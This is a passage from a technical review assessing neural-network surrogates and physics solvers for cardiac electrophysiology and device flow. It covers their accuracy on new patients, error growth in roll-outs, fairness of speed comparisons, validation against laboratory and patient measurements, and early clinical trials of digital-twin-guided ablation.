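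Errors in individual cases could also be much larger than the average. On a three-dimensional slab, the kernel method's mean activation error was 1.8%, but 1.5% of the test cases had errors above 10%. Doubling the number of training simulations slightly increased its mean error, because the linear system behind the method became more sensitive to small errors. The Fourier operator's error fell from 4.2% to 3.3% with more data.

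Centofanti and colleagues show that a learned model can interpolate between pacing sites in a heart it was trained on. They do not test it on another patient's heart. The ablation planner would need a model that works on new patients' hearts, unless the clinic ran a new set of simulations for each patient.

In *Full-field surrogate modeling of cardiac electrophysiology encoding geometric variability*, Martinez, Moscoloni and colleagues (2026) tested a network on the hearts of 13 children with tetralogy of Fallot, a birth defect that combines four abnormalities and produces very varied anatomy. Thirteen hearts are too few for training, so the researchers made 52 synthetic ones. They described each real heart as an average shape plus 12 patterns of variation, generated 10,000 new combinations of these patterns, and discarded those less probable than the least probable real heart. From the 294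 that remained, they took the four closest to each child's heart. The network trained on the 52 synthetic hearts and then predicted activation in the 13 real ones.

The 13 test patients were not entirely new to the model, because they had shaped its training set. The researchers derived the average shape and the patterns from these children, and chose synthetic hearts for their similarity to them. The average shape and 12 patterns are always enough to describe 13 shapes exactly, but a fourteenth child might have a feature that none of the patterns captures. The design is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the error rate is probably lower than it would be for a new patient.

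The mean squared error was 0.0034 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 2 to 3 milliseconds. The largest error in each child's map was between 18.8 and 27.4 milliseconds. These ventricles took only 67 to 88 milliseconds to activate completely, so every map had at least one point that was wrong by more than a fifth of the total activation time.

Zhou and colleagues ran a more demanding test by training on one group of patients and testing on another. The second group was 47 people from Amsterdam. Both groups' data went through equivalent software steps, but the hospitals used different scanners, and the operators trimmed the veins and placed landmarks differently. Even for the same pacing site, the two groups' activation maps formed separate clusters in a statistical analysis. Accuracy dropped sharply when a network made predictions for the group it wasn't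 trained on.

The researchers attribute the drop to differences in how people prepared the data rather than to physiology. If so, buying a new scanner could be enough to worsen a hospital's predictions. Training on both groups reduced the errors in each, and the network trained and tested on the combined data had a mean error of 5.8 milliseconds. Combined training is a practical remedy for known differences between hospitals, but the test still used hospitals that had supplied training data.

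### Blurred maps and missing inputs

Many of the larger errors arise because networks are usually trained to minimize average squared error, which is lowest when they predict the average of all the outcomes that fit the inputs. Suppose two hearts have identical inputs, but a certain point activates at 10 milliseconds in one and at 40 in the other. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 25 milliseconds, which is wrong by 15 in both hearts.

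The children's hearts show this effect. The solver included the Purkinje network, a tree of fast-conducting fibres that spreads the signal over the inner walls of the ventricles. In the simulations these fibres conduct almost 70 times as well as muscle does along its own fibres. An algorithm grew a separate, partly random tree for each heart. The learned model's only inputs were a position and the 12 shape numbers, so it had no direct information about where the branches ran.

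The network's predictions were therefore smoother than the solver's. The largest errors were at the start of the tree, where the solver sets activation at time zero but the network predicted it much later. Errors rose again in the last regions to activate, near the base of the heart, where the fast fibres end abruptly. Martinez and colleagues suggest encoding the position input in a way that represents fine detail better. This could sharpen the map, but the network would still have no information about where the random branches went.

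Scar causes the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues write that fibrosis maps from the patients' scans informed their simulations, but the network's inputs are the anatomy, surface area, conductivities and pacing site. Each conductivity is a single value for the whole atrium. Two patients with the same anatomy and different fibrosis would therefore get the same prediction, and a network of this design would be unusable for the patient with the scarred ventricle. Adding a scar map as an input is an obvious next step, but the training set would then have to cover scars of many shapes and positions.

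Developers can also train models to favour smooth answers. Zhou and colleagues added two penalties for roughness, and using both gave the lowest mean error. This makes sense because arrival times change gradually across healthy muscle. Where scar blocks the wave, however, two neighbouring points can activate tens of milliseconds apart, and that jump may mark the edge of the circuit the doctor is looking for. A smoothness penalty might blur the jump, and an error averaged over mostly healthy tissue would barely reflect the blurring.

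### Errors that grow from step to step

Most of these models predict arrival times because these times are much easier to learn than voltages. The voltage changes from rest to excitation within about a millimetre, while the arrival time rises by only about 2 milliseconds over the same distance. But an arrival map leaves out the shape of the voltage signal over time, which affects the ECG. *Geo-DONet* (Cang, Lyu and colleagues) describes existing learned models as restricted to activation times in single ventricles. That is slightly too sweeping, given the work on repolarisation and on children's hearts with both ventricles, but it identifies the main gap. The paper aims to predict the voltage throughout both ventricles directly from a patient's anatomy.

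In *Physics-Informed Neural Operators for Cardiac Electrophysiology*, Lydon, Kazemi and colleagues used a neural network to predict voltages on a flat sheet of tissue, 10 centimetres square. The solver openCARP supplied the training data, using a simple cell model with two variables. They simulated four kinds of wave: a straight wave, a wave spreading from a corner, a stable spiral, which resembles a regular tachycardia, and a spiral that breaks up, which resembles fibrillation. They trained the network first on the solver's voltages alone, then again with an added penalty for violating the equations.

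For the main tests, the researchers trained the network on the first 800 milliseconds of a simulation and tested it on the last 200, with a small gap between the two. In one kind of test, the network always received the solver's true voltages and predicted what came next. In the other, called a roll-out, it received its own earlier predictions, as it would have to if it replaced the solver. The table gives the errors in millivolts, and the voltage normally ranges over about 100 millivolts. One version of the network predicted a single moment at a time and the other predicted five.

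| Wave | One moment, true inputs | One moment, roll-out | Five moments, true inputs | Five moments, roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 25.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| From a corner | 1.8 | 37.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Stable spiral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Spiral breaking up | 2.0 | 39.6 | 7.6 | 19.3 |

With true inputs the errors are mostly tiny, but three of the four waves went badly wrong when the one-moment version had to use its own output. A simple model explains why. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error δ, the error after n steps is:

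eₙ = δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.5 millivolts, and the prediction covers 200 milliseconds in 40 steps. If L is 0.9, old errors fade and the total stays below 5 millivolts. If L is 1, the errors add up to 20 millivolts. If L is 1.1, the formula gives 221 millivolts, which exceeds the whole voltage range and makes the prediction useless. The stable spiral behaves like the first case, and it also keeps repeating a pattern from the training period. Predicting five moments at once helps with the other waves because the network reuses its own output less often.

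The physics penalty also helped, cutting the five-moment roll-out error for the corner wave from 37.5 millivolts to 1.1. But the table shows only the best of three ways of balancing the penalty against the data. For the straight wave, the three gave five-moment roll-out errors of 2.0, 4.4 and 37.8 millivolts. In one of the one-moment versions, the prediction failed completely, with an error of 194 millivolts. A developer would have to know in advance which balance to use for a new patient.

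The spiral that breaks up remained difficult with every method. When the researchers extended the simulation to 2.5 seconds, the five-moment versions had roll-out errors of 41 to 44 millivolts. The researchers concluded that the physics penalty was not enough to capture the later behaviour of this chaotic wave. Small numerical errors also grow in a conventional solver's simulation of fibrillation, so nobody should expect two programs to produce exactly the same voltages for long. A better test might compare features such as how many spirals form and how long they last.

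Unfamiliar waves also increased the errors. A network trained only on waves from a corner had an error of 0.3 millivolts on another corner wave and 6.8 on a spiral, about 25 times as much. The shape of the spiral was still recognisable, and most of the error was in the height of the voltage. A network trained on spirals did better on corner waves, with an error of 1.3 millivolts. Changing the tissue's conductivity had a smaller effect. Three unseen conductivities raised the error by 31%, but the researchers picked them at random from the same range as the training values, so this was mostly a test of interpolation. All these tests used true inputs at every step, so they do not show how the errors would grow in a roll-out.

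### Predicting how muscle moves

Learned models of the heart's mechanics predict displacement, or how far each point moves under load. Zhou and colleagues tested their coordinate method on 1,000 simulated shells shaped roughly like a left ventricle, varying the cavity size, wall thickness, stiffness and pressure. The mean error was 0.35 millimetres, about 17% of the average displacement of about 2 millimetres. The shells were much simpler than real ventricles.

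Training data for real anatomy are also scarce. In *Shape-informed cardiac mechanics surrogates in data-scarce regimes*, Carrara, Hirschvogel and colleagues (2026) use two models. The first learns to describe the shape of a left ventricle with a short list of numbers and can generate synthetic ventricles for training. The second uses that description to predict the displacement at each point in the ventricle. It locates the points with coordinates based on the ventricle's anatomy, which they say improves its predictions across different hearts.

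Separating shape from physics lets the shape model learn from scans alone, without a mechanics simulation for each one. Synthetic hearts can fill the gaps between real examples, as in the work on tetralogy of Fallot, but they may not include a deformity that was missing from the original scans. A low displacement error also would not guarantee that the predicted stress was right, as Cao and Song found for solids with holes.

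### How fair the speed comparisons are

All of these networks are fast once trained. Martinez and colleagues report 0.245 milliseconds per prediction, on an ordinary processor, after 12 minutes of training. For the other electrical models, the published times give these ratios:

| Model | Solver | Learned model | Speed-up | Simulations for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | About 1 minute | 0.12 ms | 500,000 | 308,700 |
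| Centofanti and colleagues, Fourier operator | About 4 minutes | 8.5 ms | 28,000 | 2,000 |
| Centofanti and colleagues, kernel method | About 4 minutes | 56 ms | 4,300 | 2,000 |
| Lydon and colleagues | 40 seconds | About 1 second | 40 | 1 per kind of wave in the main tests |

The ratios leave out the time needed to generate the training data. Running 1,600 simulations of one ventricle at 4 minutes each takes more than four days, so a doctor who wanted a few hundred maps of that heart would get them sooner from the solver. Zhou and colleagues' network works on new patients, so the time spent on its training data can be spread across many of them. If a clinic needed 1,000 maps per patient, the network would start to save computing time overall after about 309 patients.

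A network's reported speed-up also depends on the solver it is compared with. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed such comparisons in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Of 76 articles that claimed a network outperformed a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak method for the comparison. A comparison can be weak because the solver is calculating a far more accurate answer than the network, or because a much more efficient solver exists. They also found evidence that researchers under-report negative results.

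The review did not cover heart models, but its two tests are easy to apply to them. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy. If a network is off by several percent, it should be compared with a solver running on a coarser mesh. In three dimensions, doubling both the element size and the time step cuts the solver's work about 16-fold, which would make little difference to a speed-up of 500,000. On the flat sheet used by Lydon and colleagues, doubling both twice would cut the work 64-fold, more than the network's advantage.

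Heart solvers work poorly on coarse meshes, though, and most programs in the 2011 benchmark did badly with elements of 0.5 millimetres. The flat sheet used elements of 0.25 millimetres, so there may be little room to make them larger, although its simpler cell model might work with a coarser mesh. Someone would have to run the coarser simulations to find out.

The second test is to compare the network with the most efficient conventional method. For arrival times, this is often an eikonal model. Centofanti and colleagues say that eikonal models need extremely little computation, but they timed their networks against the full monodomain equation. In the earlier example of the atria, a simplified model was about 40 times faster than the full equation, so a network's speed-up over such a model would be about 40 times smaller. A network that runs in milliseconds would still be much faster. For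 repolarisation times, Centofanti and colleagues know of no equivalent simplified model, so the case for a learned model is stronger.

Some later work has used tougher comparisons. Zhou and colleagues timed their network against a solver that ran on a modern graphics processor. Cao and Song reported that a classical approximation beat their network by most measures, and Dovelos reported that certified predictions were barely faster than certified solves. These examples are encouraging but too few to show that the habits McGreivy and Hakim criticised have disappeared.

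A developer can also fairly reply that total computing time is the wrong measure for some uses. During a procedure, the doctor cares about how long each result takes, so a network that took a month to train can still be the only practical choice if the result has to arrive within a second.

### A perfect copy of an imperfect solver

Zhou and colleagues note that catheter mapping systems are typically uncertain by 5 to 10 milliseconds, and conclude that their network's error is clinically acceptable. This comparison suggests only that the network, on average, adds no more error than a catheter measurement would. It does not show that the network's predictions are within 5 milliseconds of a catheter's recordings, because the researchers compared the network only with their solver.

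A network will reproduce the assumptions in its reference simulations. The fibres in the atria came from an atlas. In the children's hearts, an algorithm generated the Purkinje trees because no scan can show these fibres accurately in a living patient. The simulations also gave every child's heart the same electrical properties. Martinez and colleagues also used elements averaging one millimetre, with a special integration rule to correct the wave speed, and did not check the resulting maps against measurements from the patients.

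More simulations from the same solver cannot reveal such mistakes. A network that copied them perfectly would have a test error of zero.

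## Simulations tested against measurements, and how accurate they need to be

Researchers have compared simulations with measurements from laboratory rigs, animals and patients. These studies tested conventional solvers, but they also matter for learned models, because a network trained on a solver would inherit the solver's errors and is unlikely to match the patient more accurately than the solver does.

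Whether a simulation is good enough depends both on how far it is from the measurements and on how close the patient is to the point where the doctor would decide differently.

### Distance from the threshold

Fractional flow reserve is a simple example. It is the blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a coronary artery divided by the pressure before it, at maximum blood flow. A value of 1 means the narrowing has no effect, and doctors generally consider a stent or a bypass at 0.80 or below. They can measure the ratio with a pressure wire inside the artery, or software such as HeartFlow can calculate it from a CT scan.

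Suppose the software's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A patient whose true value is 0.85 does not need treatment by this criterion. The software misclassifies this patient if its result is at least 0.05 too low, which is one standard deviation and happens about 16% of the time. For a patient at 0.90, the result has to be at least 0.10 too low, which happens about 2% of the time.

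| True value | Wrong side of 0.80, standard deviation 0.05 | Wrong side of 0.80, standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 42% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 2% | Under 0.001% |

More accurate software would help the patient at 0.85 a great deal and the patient at 0.81 only a little. A mistake at 0.81 probably also does less harm, since that artery is almost as obstructed as the ones doctors treat. A hospital that sees many patients near the threshold needs better software than one whose patients are mostly healthy or severely ill.

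Hariharan, D’Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, turned this idea into a rule for medical devices. They simulated a blood-like fluid flowing through a nozzle that narrows to 4 millimetres. The question was whether viscous shear stress, the friction between layers of the fluid, would be strong enough to damage red blood cells. If S is the simulated stress, D the measured stress and T the stress that damages cells, the rule compares two distances:

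E = |S − D|  and  Ω = |T − S|

The simulation passes if E is smaller than Ω and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

The simulation passed at a flow of about 2.2 litres a minute (a Reynolds number of 3,500), where its peak stress was about 33% off, but failed at about 4.1 litres a minute (6,500), where it was only 17 to 20% off. Damaging cells takes more than 100 pascals, with the exact figure depending on how long the stress lasts. At the slower flow, the simulated and measured peaks were both below 60 pascals, too low to damage cells. At the faster flow, the measured peak was about 110 pascals, so a modest error could change whether the simulation predicted damage.

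Hariharan and colleagues calculated that more than eight samples, instead of five, would separate the two intervals at one of the failing locations. However, repeating an experiment does not remove an error shared by every repeat, such as a wrong viscosity. They also warn that a pass applies only to the question being tested. The same simulation misjudged where the flow rejoins the wall after the nozzle widens, so it may be unsuitable for predicting clots.

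### Blind tests on a nozzle and a blood pump

The nozzle is part of a larger FDA project on how well engineers can simulate medical devices. *Assessment of CFD Performance in Simulations of an Idealized Medical Device* (Stewart, Paterson and colleagues, 2012), the project's first study, collected simulations from 28 groups at five flow rates. Three laboratories measured the real flow by filming tiny particles in a sheet of laser light. The simulations differed considerably from one another and from the measurements, partly because groups used turbulence models, which are simplified descriptions of chaotic flow, in parts of the nozzle where the flow was still smooth.

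The measurements were much more consistent. *FDA Benchmark Medical Device Flow Models for CFD Validation* (Malinauskas et al., 2017) reports that the laboratories agreed to within 10% when the flow was clearly smooth or clearly turbulent. The laboratories agreed less well at the flow rate in between, where small differences at the inlet had large effects downstream.

The second study used a small centrifugal blood pump. *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study* (Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 24 submissions covering six combinations of flow rate and pump speed. Participants received the pump's shape, the fluid's properties and the measured inflow, but none of the results they had to predict.

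Ten of the 24 submissions predicted the pressure within two standard deviations of the measured mean at all six settings. None of those ten also predicted the velocity within 20% in every region the researchers checked, although one missed by less than a percentage point. Only eight participants predicted how much the pump would damage blood cells, and the researchers set aside two of those results because they suspected reporting errors. One of the remaining six was within one standard deviation of the measurement at every setting. The other five were that close in 8 of their 30 predictions, and many of the rest were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

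The participant with the best blood-damage results overestimated the pressure at every setting. Ponnaluri and colleagues suspect the good results were luck, because the usual damage formula can produce almost any answer depending on its empirical coefficients. A company that validated only the blood-damage result could therefore approve a model that gets the flow wrong and fails on the next design.

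Mesh error probably explains little of this spread. The submitted meshes ranged from about half a million to 76.5 million cells, and accuracy was not strongly linked to mesh size. In *Resistance valves in circulatory loops have a significant impact* (2023), refining the mesh of the same pump from 8 million to 20 million cells at one setting changed the pressure by about 2% and the blood damage by about 3%. Mesh error was also small in *Computational fluid dynamics modeling of coronary artery blood flow using OpenFOAM* (2024), where maximum exit speeds in the FDA nozzle and one patient's coronary artery differed by less than 0.7% across five meshes. A mesh study is necessary, but it would not have revealed most of the error in the pump simulations.

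The participants did much better when they only had to predict how blood damage changed from one setting to another. In one group of five, 20 of 25 such predictions were within one standard deviation. This supports using simulation to choose between designs. Malinauskas and colleagues cite an international standard for implanted circulatory support devices that also treats flow simulation as better suited to comparing designs than to predicting absolute values.

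However, this test was easy to pass because measured blood damage varied widely between repeats. Its standard deviation was 58% to 133% of the mean, depending on the setting. At the most variable setting, a prediction of no damage would have been within one standard deviation of the mean. Measured damage also did not differ significantly among four of the six settings.

Even precise laboratory work can introduce a mismatch between simulation and measurement. *Rupture point is associated with divergent hemodynamics in intracranial aneurysms* (2024) compared simulated flow in brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, with flow in laboratory replicas. The two matched well when the researchers aligned the replica carefully. After they repositioned it under the microscope, two measurements of the same replica could differ more from each other than from the simulation.

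An ASME standard for fluid simulations, V&V 20, accounts for such noise by combining the numerical, input and experimental uncertainties:

U² = U_num² + U_inp² + U_exp²

The model's own error then lies between E − U and E + U, where E is now the signed mismatch. If U is much larger than the magnitude of E, engineers cannot tell from the experiment whether the model is good, and they have to reduce the noise before they try to improve the model.

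### Digital twins and catheters in 18 patients

In *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions* (2025), Waight, Prakosa and colleagues compared simulations with catheter recordings from 18 patients with the same condition as the patient with the scarred ventricle. They built a model, or digital twin, of each patient's heart and paced it from seven sites, before and after virtual burns, to find the ablation targets.

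The doctors then mapped and treated the patients without seeing the predictions, and the modellers did not see the doctors' results. During a tachycardia, the doctors looked for electrical activity between beats, which marks the narrow channel that keeps the circuit going. They found it in 16 of the 43 tachycardias they triggered. In 13 of those 16, the site was within 5 millimetres (about the radius of a typical burn) of a predicted target.

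The researchers also divided each left ventricle into 17 standard regions, 306 in all. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Critical site found by catheter | No critical site found |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a target | 13 | 47 |
| Model predicted no target | 3 | 243 |

The models therefore found 81.3% of the critical regions, but only 21.7% of the regions they flagged contained a site that the doctors had found. This is still much better than chance, since 60 regions flagged at random would have included about three with a critical site, compared with the models' 13. Of the unflagged regions, 98.8% were clear, but this is less impressive because about 95% of all regions were clear.

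Waight and colleagues suggest that many of the 47 apparent false alarms were real circuits that the doctors missed. The models were paced from more places than the patients were, and without the anaesthetics or heart drugs that might suppress a tachycardia. They also predicted circuits that would appear only after the first burns. More than 40% of the predicted channels were on the outer surface of the heart, which the doctors mapped in only five patients.

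These explanations are plausible, but the study provides no way to distinguish a circuit the doctors missed from one that exists only in the model. All 18 models developed tachycardia, including those of three patients in whom the doctors could not trigger a regular tachycardia. The 81.3% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 16 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 55% to 95%. Nobody knows how well the models did on the 27 tachycardias where the doctors found no critical signal.

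The comparison with the doctors' burns is similarly mixed. Of 709 burns, 60.1% were within 5 millimetres of a predicted target, and the average distance was 6.1 millimetres. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because the 5-millimetre margin greatly enlarges the area that counts as a match. An average predicted target covered about 2 square centimetres, and if it was round, the margin would make it about 2.6 times as large. On the other hand, the MRI model was aligned with the catheter map by hand, and errors in that alignment may have caused some real matches to be counted as misses.

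Waight and colleagues conclude that the models predict many features of the real circuits but have limited spatial resolution. On this evidence, a doctor could reasonably use such a model to decide where to look first. The doctor would need stronger evidence to burn every predicted site without mapping, because most predicted regions had no confirmed circuit. A network trained on these simulations could produce the targets faster, but they would need the same confirmation.

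### How strong a field kills heart muscle

In pulsed field ablation, the physical uncertainty is much easier to compare with the numerical error. Dovelos's proven lesion depth of 3.50 to 3.75 millimetres assumed a lethal electric field threshold of 700 volts per centimetre, but nobody knows that threshold nearly as precisely.

In *Is a single lethal electric field threshold sufficient to characterize the lesion* (2025), Petras, Amoros Figueras and colleagues tested the usual single-threshold model on six pigs. They applied pulses of 1,000 or 2,000 volts to the outside of the heart, waited at least three hours, and stained the tissue to show where cells had died. They then simulated the procedure using a CT scan of another pig and tried thresholds from 200 to 1,000 volts per centimetre.

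| Peak voltage | Thresholds that fit the depth (V/cm) | Thresholds that fit the width (V/cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 V | 200–600 | 580–1,000 |
| 2,000 V | 270–500 | 790–1,000 |

These figures are for lesions that did not go all the way through the heart wall. A threshold near 590 could just about fit both the width and depth of the lesions made at 1,000 volts, but no single threshold could fit both at 2,000 volts. The real lesions were rounder than the simulated ones. Their median width was 1.2 times their depth, while the simulated lesions were always at least 1.6 times as wide as they were deep. Doubling the voltage also increased the real lesions' median depth by 70%, compared with 45% to 65% in the simulations.

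The choice of lethal threshold can have a large effect on treatment. The field in Dovelos's model is proportional to the voltage, so halving the threshold has the same effect as doubling the voltage. At 2,000 volts and a threshold of 700, the proven depth of the lesion is 5.50 to 6.00 millimetres. The lesion would be just as deep at 1,000 volts if the threshold were 350, which is inside both ranges that fitted the depth in pigs. At 1,000 volts, lowering the threshold from 700 to 350 deepens the lesion by about 2 millimetres, while the numerical uncertainty is at most half a millimetre.

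Measuring the threshold more carefully would help only partly, because the threshold depends on the pulses. Kos, Mattison and colleagues (2023) tested pig and human hearts and describe the threshold as greatly dependent on the number and duration of the pulses (*Determination of lethal electric field threshold for pulsed field ablation*). Published values range from 268 to 2,000 volts per centimetre, according to Petras and colleagues. Manufacturers do not disclose the exact pulse settings of their commercial systems (*Controlling pulsed field ablation efficacy during ablation procedures*, 2026), so an outside researcher cannot look up the right value.

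The mismatch in shape is still unexplained. Anić, Ivorra and colleagues (2026), in *Pulsed field ablation*, review the evidence and confirm that lesions in the ventricles are substantially deeper than models predict. Accounting for the muscle's higher conductivity along its fibres does not close the gap, and sometimes makes the predicted lesion even shallower. One hypothesis is that a long muscle cell is easier to kill when it lies across the field, because the field then acts on more of its membrane. Using different thresholds for different fibre directions gives a reasonable fit, but only partly explains the discrepancy.

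Catheter placement and treatment technique add further variation. In *Application repetition and electrode–tissue contact result in deeper lesions* (2024), one application produced lesions averaging 3.5 millimetres deep in pig ventricles, and several applications at the same spot produced 4.4 millimetres. In potatoes, a common stand-in for tissue, the average depth rose from 1.0 millimetre without contact to 5.4 millimetres when researchers pressed the catheter with 30 grams of force. Potatoes are a crude model of a heart, but a simulation that assumes the wrong contact would be of little use even if it were otherwise accurate.

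This scatter also weakens validation. In *Pulsed-field ablation*, Meckes, Emami and colleagues (2022) checked their single-threshold model against animal data from earlier studies. Dovelos reports that the measured depth in those data at 2,200 volts was 6.5 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Meckes and colleagues predicted 6.16 millimetres, and Dovelos proved a range of 5.75 to 7.50 for a similar catheter. Both results are consistent with the animal measurements, but so are those of many other models.

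### Whether a small extra error matters

Developers of learned models could argue from these results that there is little point in rejecting a network because its field differs from the solver's by 1%, when the lethal threshold is uncertain by a factor of two. Halving the threshold moves the edge of the lesion by about 2 millimetres, so a 1% error in the field would move it by only about 0.03 millimetres.

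The rule for combining independent errors supports this argument. Return to the coronary software with a standard deviation of 0.05, and suppose a network replaces its solver and adds an independent error of 0.01. The total is

√(0.05² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.051

For the patient at 0.85, the chance of a wrong classification rises from 15.9% to 16.3%. A company could reasonably accept that increase to get an answer within seconds, and it might gain more accuracy by using the saved computing time to explore uncertain inputs.

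The argument assumes that the network's error is about the same size for every patient. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 could also come from a network that is exactly right for 99 patients and off by 0.10 for the hundredth. If the hundredth patient's true value is 0.85 and the network's estimate is 0.10 too low, the chance of a wrong classification is about 84%. This network and one with equal errors for all patients would have the same average error on a test set, so the doctor cannot tell which one the clinic has bought.

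Uncertainty in the inputs is easier to manage than the network's error because people can measure it and calculate its effect on the result. Laboratories can test the lethal threshold for a given pulse, and engineers can run the model across the plausible range. A doctor who sees that a lesion could be 3.5 to 6 millimetres deep can choose a higher voltage or apply the pulses again. The doctor can't get a similar range for the network's error in a particular patient unless the network has a proven error bound.

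The two uncertainties can also interact. Scarred heart muscle conducts electricity better than healthy muscle, according to *Biophysics and electrophysiology of pulsed field ablation* (2024), so a patient with a large scar may have tissue whose conductivity is outside the range a developer used to train a network. Running the network over the uncertain inputs could then include values for which it is least reliable. Dovelos's impedance predictions were also least reliable outside their training range.

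A network may also hide uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues' atrial network, for example, does not account for fibre direction, so a doctor could not use it to find out how much the unknown directions matter.

This objection is somewhat unfair to learned models, because solvers also have errors that no choice of inputs can reveal. An engineer could run the standard ablation model with every threshold from 200 to 1,000 volts per centimetre and never produce the rounder lesions that Petras and colleagues typically found in pigs. That error has no proven limit, and it may also be largest in an unusual patient. But a network trained on the same model would have that error in addition to its own.

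How much the extra error matters therefore depends partly on whether anyone can check it for the patient being treated. A certificate makes this possible for the steady electric field in pulsed field ablation, but not for a wave circling a scar. When the field's error can be checked, the uncertain threshold is the more serious problem in pulsed field ablation.

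## Clinical trials and products already used on patients

Doctors have already used both solvers and learned models on patients. In small trials, they have guided ablations with simulations that solve the equations for the heart's electrical activity. For coronary arteries, the FDA has cleared both software that solves the equations of blood flow and software that estimates the answer with neural networks.

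People use the term "digital twin" both for simulations and for 3D images of a heart that involve no physics, which obscures the difference.

### Ten patients treated from simulated hearts

TWIN-VT is the trial closest to the case of the patient with the scarred ventricle. Jonathan Chrispin, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues reported it in *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026. All the participants had survived a heart attack and developed ventricular tachycardia. The FDA granted an investigational device exemption, which lets doctors use an unapproved device in a study, but limited the trial to one hospital and ten people.

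This team's heart models solve the physics equations. In the mapping study of 18 patients, which shares two researchers with TWIN-VT, Waight and colleagues ran the solver openCARP on meshes of about four million nodes. In TWIN-VT, the doctors loaded the predicted targets into the system that guides the catheter. They aimed only at those targets instead of searching for their own, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. This reliance on the predictions means the model had high influence in the FDA's terms.

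At the end of the procedure, the doctors could not trigger tachycardia in any of the ten patients, and none had complications. Reports differ on recurrence. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* says all ten were free of arrhythmia more than a year later. *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), epocrates' summary of the letter, says eight were free of arrhythmia over an average of about 13 months and two had early recurrences.

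Both counts describe the same events. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Doctors Used ‘Digital Twins’ of Patients’ Hearts to Fix Their Irregular Heartbeats*, two patients each had an episode within a month of the procedure, which their implanted defibrillators stopped, and neither has had another. So eight patients had no recurrence at all, and all ten had none after the first month.

Ten patients leave a lot of uncertainty under either count:

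| Outcome | Patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No tachycardia could be triggered afterwards | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| No recurrence | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| No recurrence after the first month | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Complications around the procedure | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

The 69% figure is an estimate of how low the true success rate could be. If the rate is p, the chance that all ten patients do well is p¹⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 0.69.

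Johns Hopkins compares its 100% success rate with a long-term rate of 60% for ordinary ablation. If the true rate were 60%, at least eight of ten patients would do well about 17% of the time, so eight successes are weak evidence of an improvement. All ten would do well only 0.6% of the time. The claim that simulation beats the usual treatment therefore depends on leaving out the two early episodes. That may be reasonable, since burned tissue needs time to heal, but only if the 60% figure also excludes early episodes.

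The ten-out-of-ten result at the end of the procedure is weak evidence that the simulations helped. In the mapping study, doctors who never saw the simulations also prevented tachycardia from being triggered in 16 of 18 patients. At that success rate, ten successes in ten patients would happen by chance about 31% of the time.

TWIN-VT had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the simulation from that of a good MRI scan or an experienced team. Babak Nazer, a cardiac electrophysiologist who was not involved, said larger studies would show whether the method is "a game-changer or a physiologically elegant widget". Smithsonian magazine reports that procedures took about 30 minutes instead of the usual three hours, which would be a large benefit if other hospitals could match it.

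The team is also working on a desktop version that would give doctors results in minutes. A learned model could provide that speed, but the results from these ten patients would not be direct evidence for it, because their doctors followed a solver's predictions. The team could run the solver and the learned model on the same ten hearts and check whether their targets match. A match would be encouraging, though ten hearts cover very few scar shapes.

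### A digital twin without any physics

InEurHeart is a larger, randomised trial with a control group. It enrolled 113 patients at 14 centres in four countries, according to IHU Liryc (2026), the French heart institute that coordinated it. Doctors treated about half the patients with the help of a "digital twin" made by inHEART, a company that grew out of the institute, and the rest conventionally. The results appeared in the *European Heart Journal* in February 2026.

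*Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*, BiotechHunter's copy of this trial's registration, describes the twin as an image-based 3D model containing the anatomy and the main ablation targets. The FDA's 2024 summary for inHEART's software lists tools for tracing, displaying and measuring the heart, and mentions no electrical simulation. The twin therefore contained no physics, and any machine learning was used only to trace the scan.

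The FDA's summary shows how differently regulators test software of this kind. The company trained a network on 796 CT scans that people had traced, then tested it on 100 others. After experts had corrected the network's output, its surfaces were on average 1.17 millimetres from the reference. The summary gives results for the chambers and large vessels but none for scar, which is what the doctor wants to find and which appears on CT mainly as a thinned wall. The company did not need to show how electricity would move through the heart, because it does not claim that the software predicts this.

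The trial's main measure was how long the procedure took, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart)*. IHU Liryc reports that it fell from 149 minutes to 120. After a year, 77% of the image-guided group had no recurrence, compared with 67% of the other group.

IHU Liryc calls this increased effectiveness, but the trial was too small to establish that. The percentages correspond to roughly 43 of 56 patients treated using the images and 38 of 57 treated with the conventional method. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the conventional method to 27 in favour of the images. Major complications occurred in one patient (1.8%) in the image group and two (3.5%) in the conventional group.

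The time saving may also vary between hospitals. *VT ablation based on CT imaging substrate visualization* compared 48 patients treated using inHEART's models with 48 treated conventionally and found no significant difference in time, averaging 158 minutes with the models and 151 without. The randomised result deserves more weight, but a doctor who already works quickly may gain little from the images.

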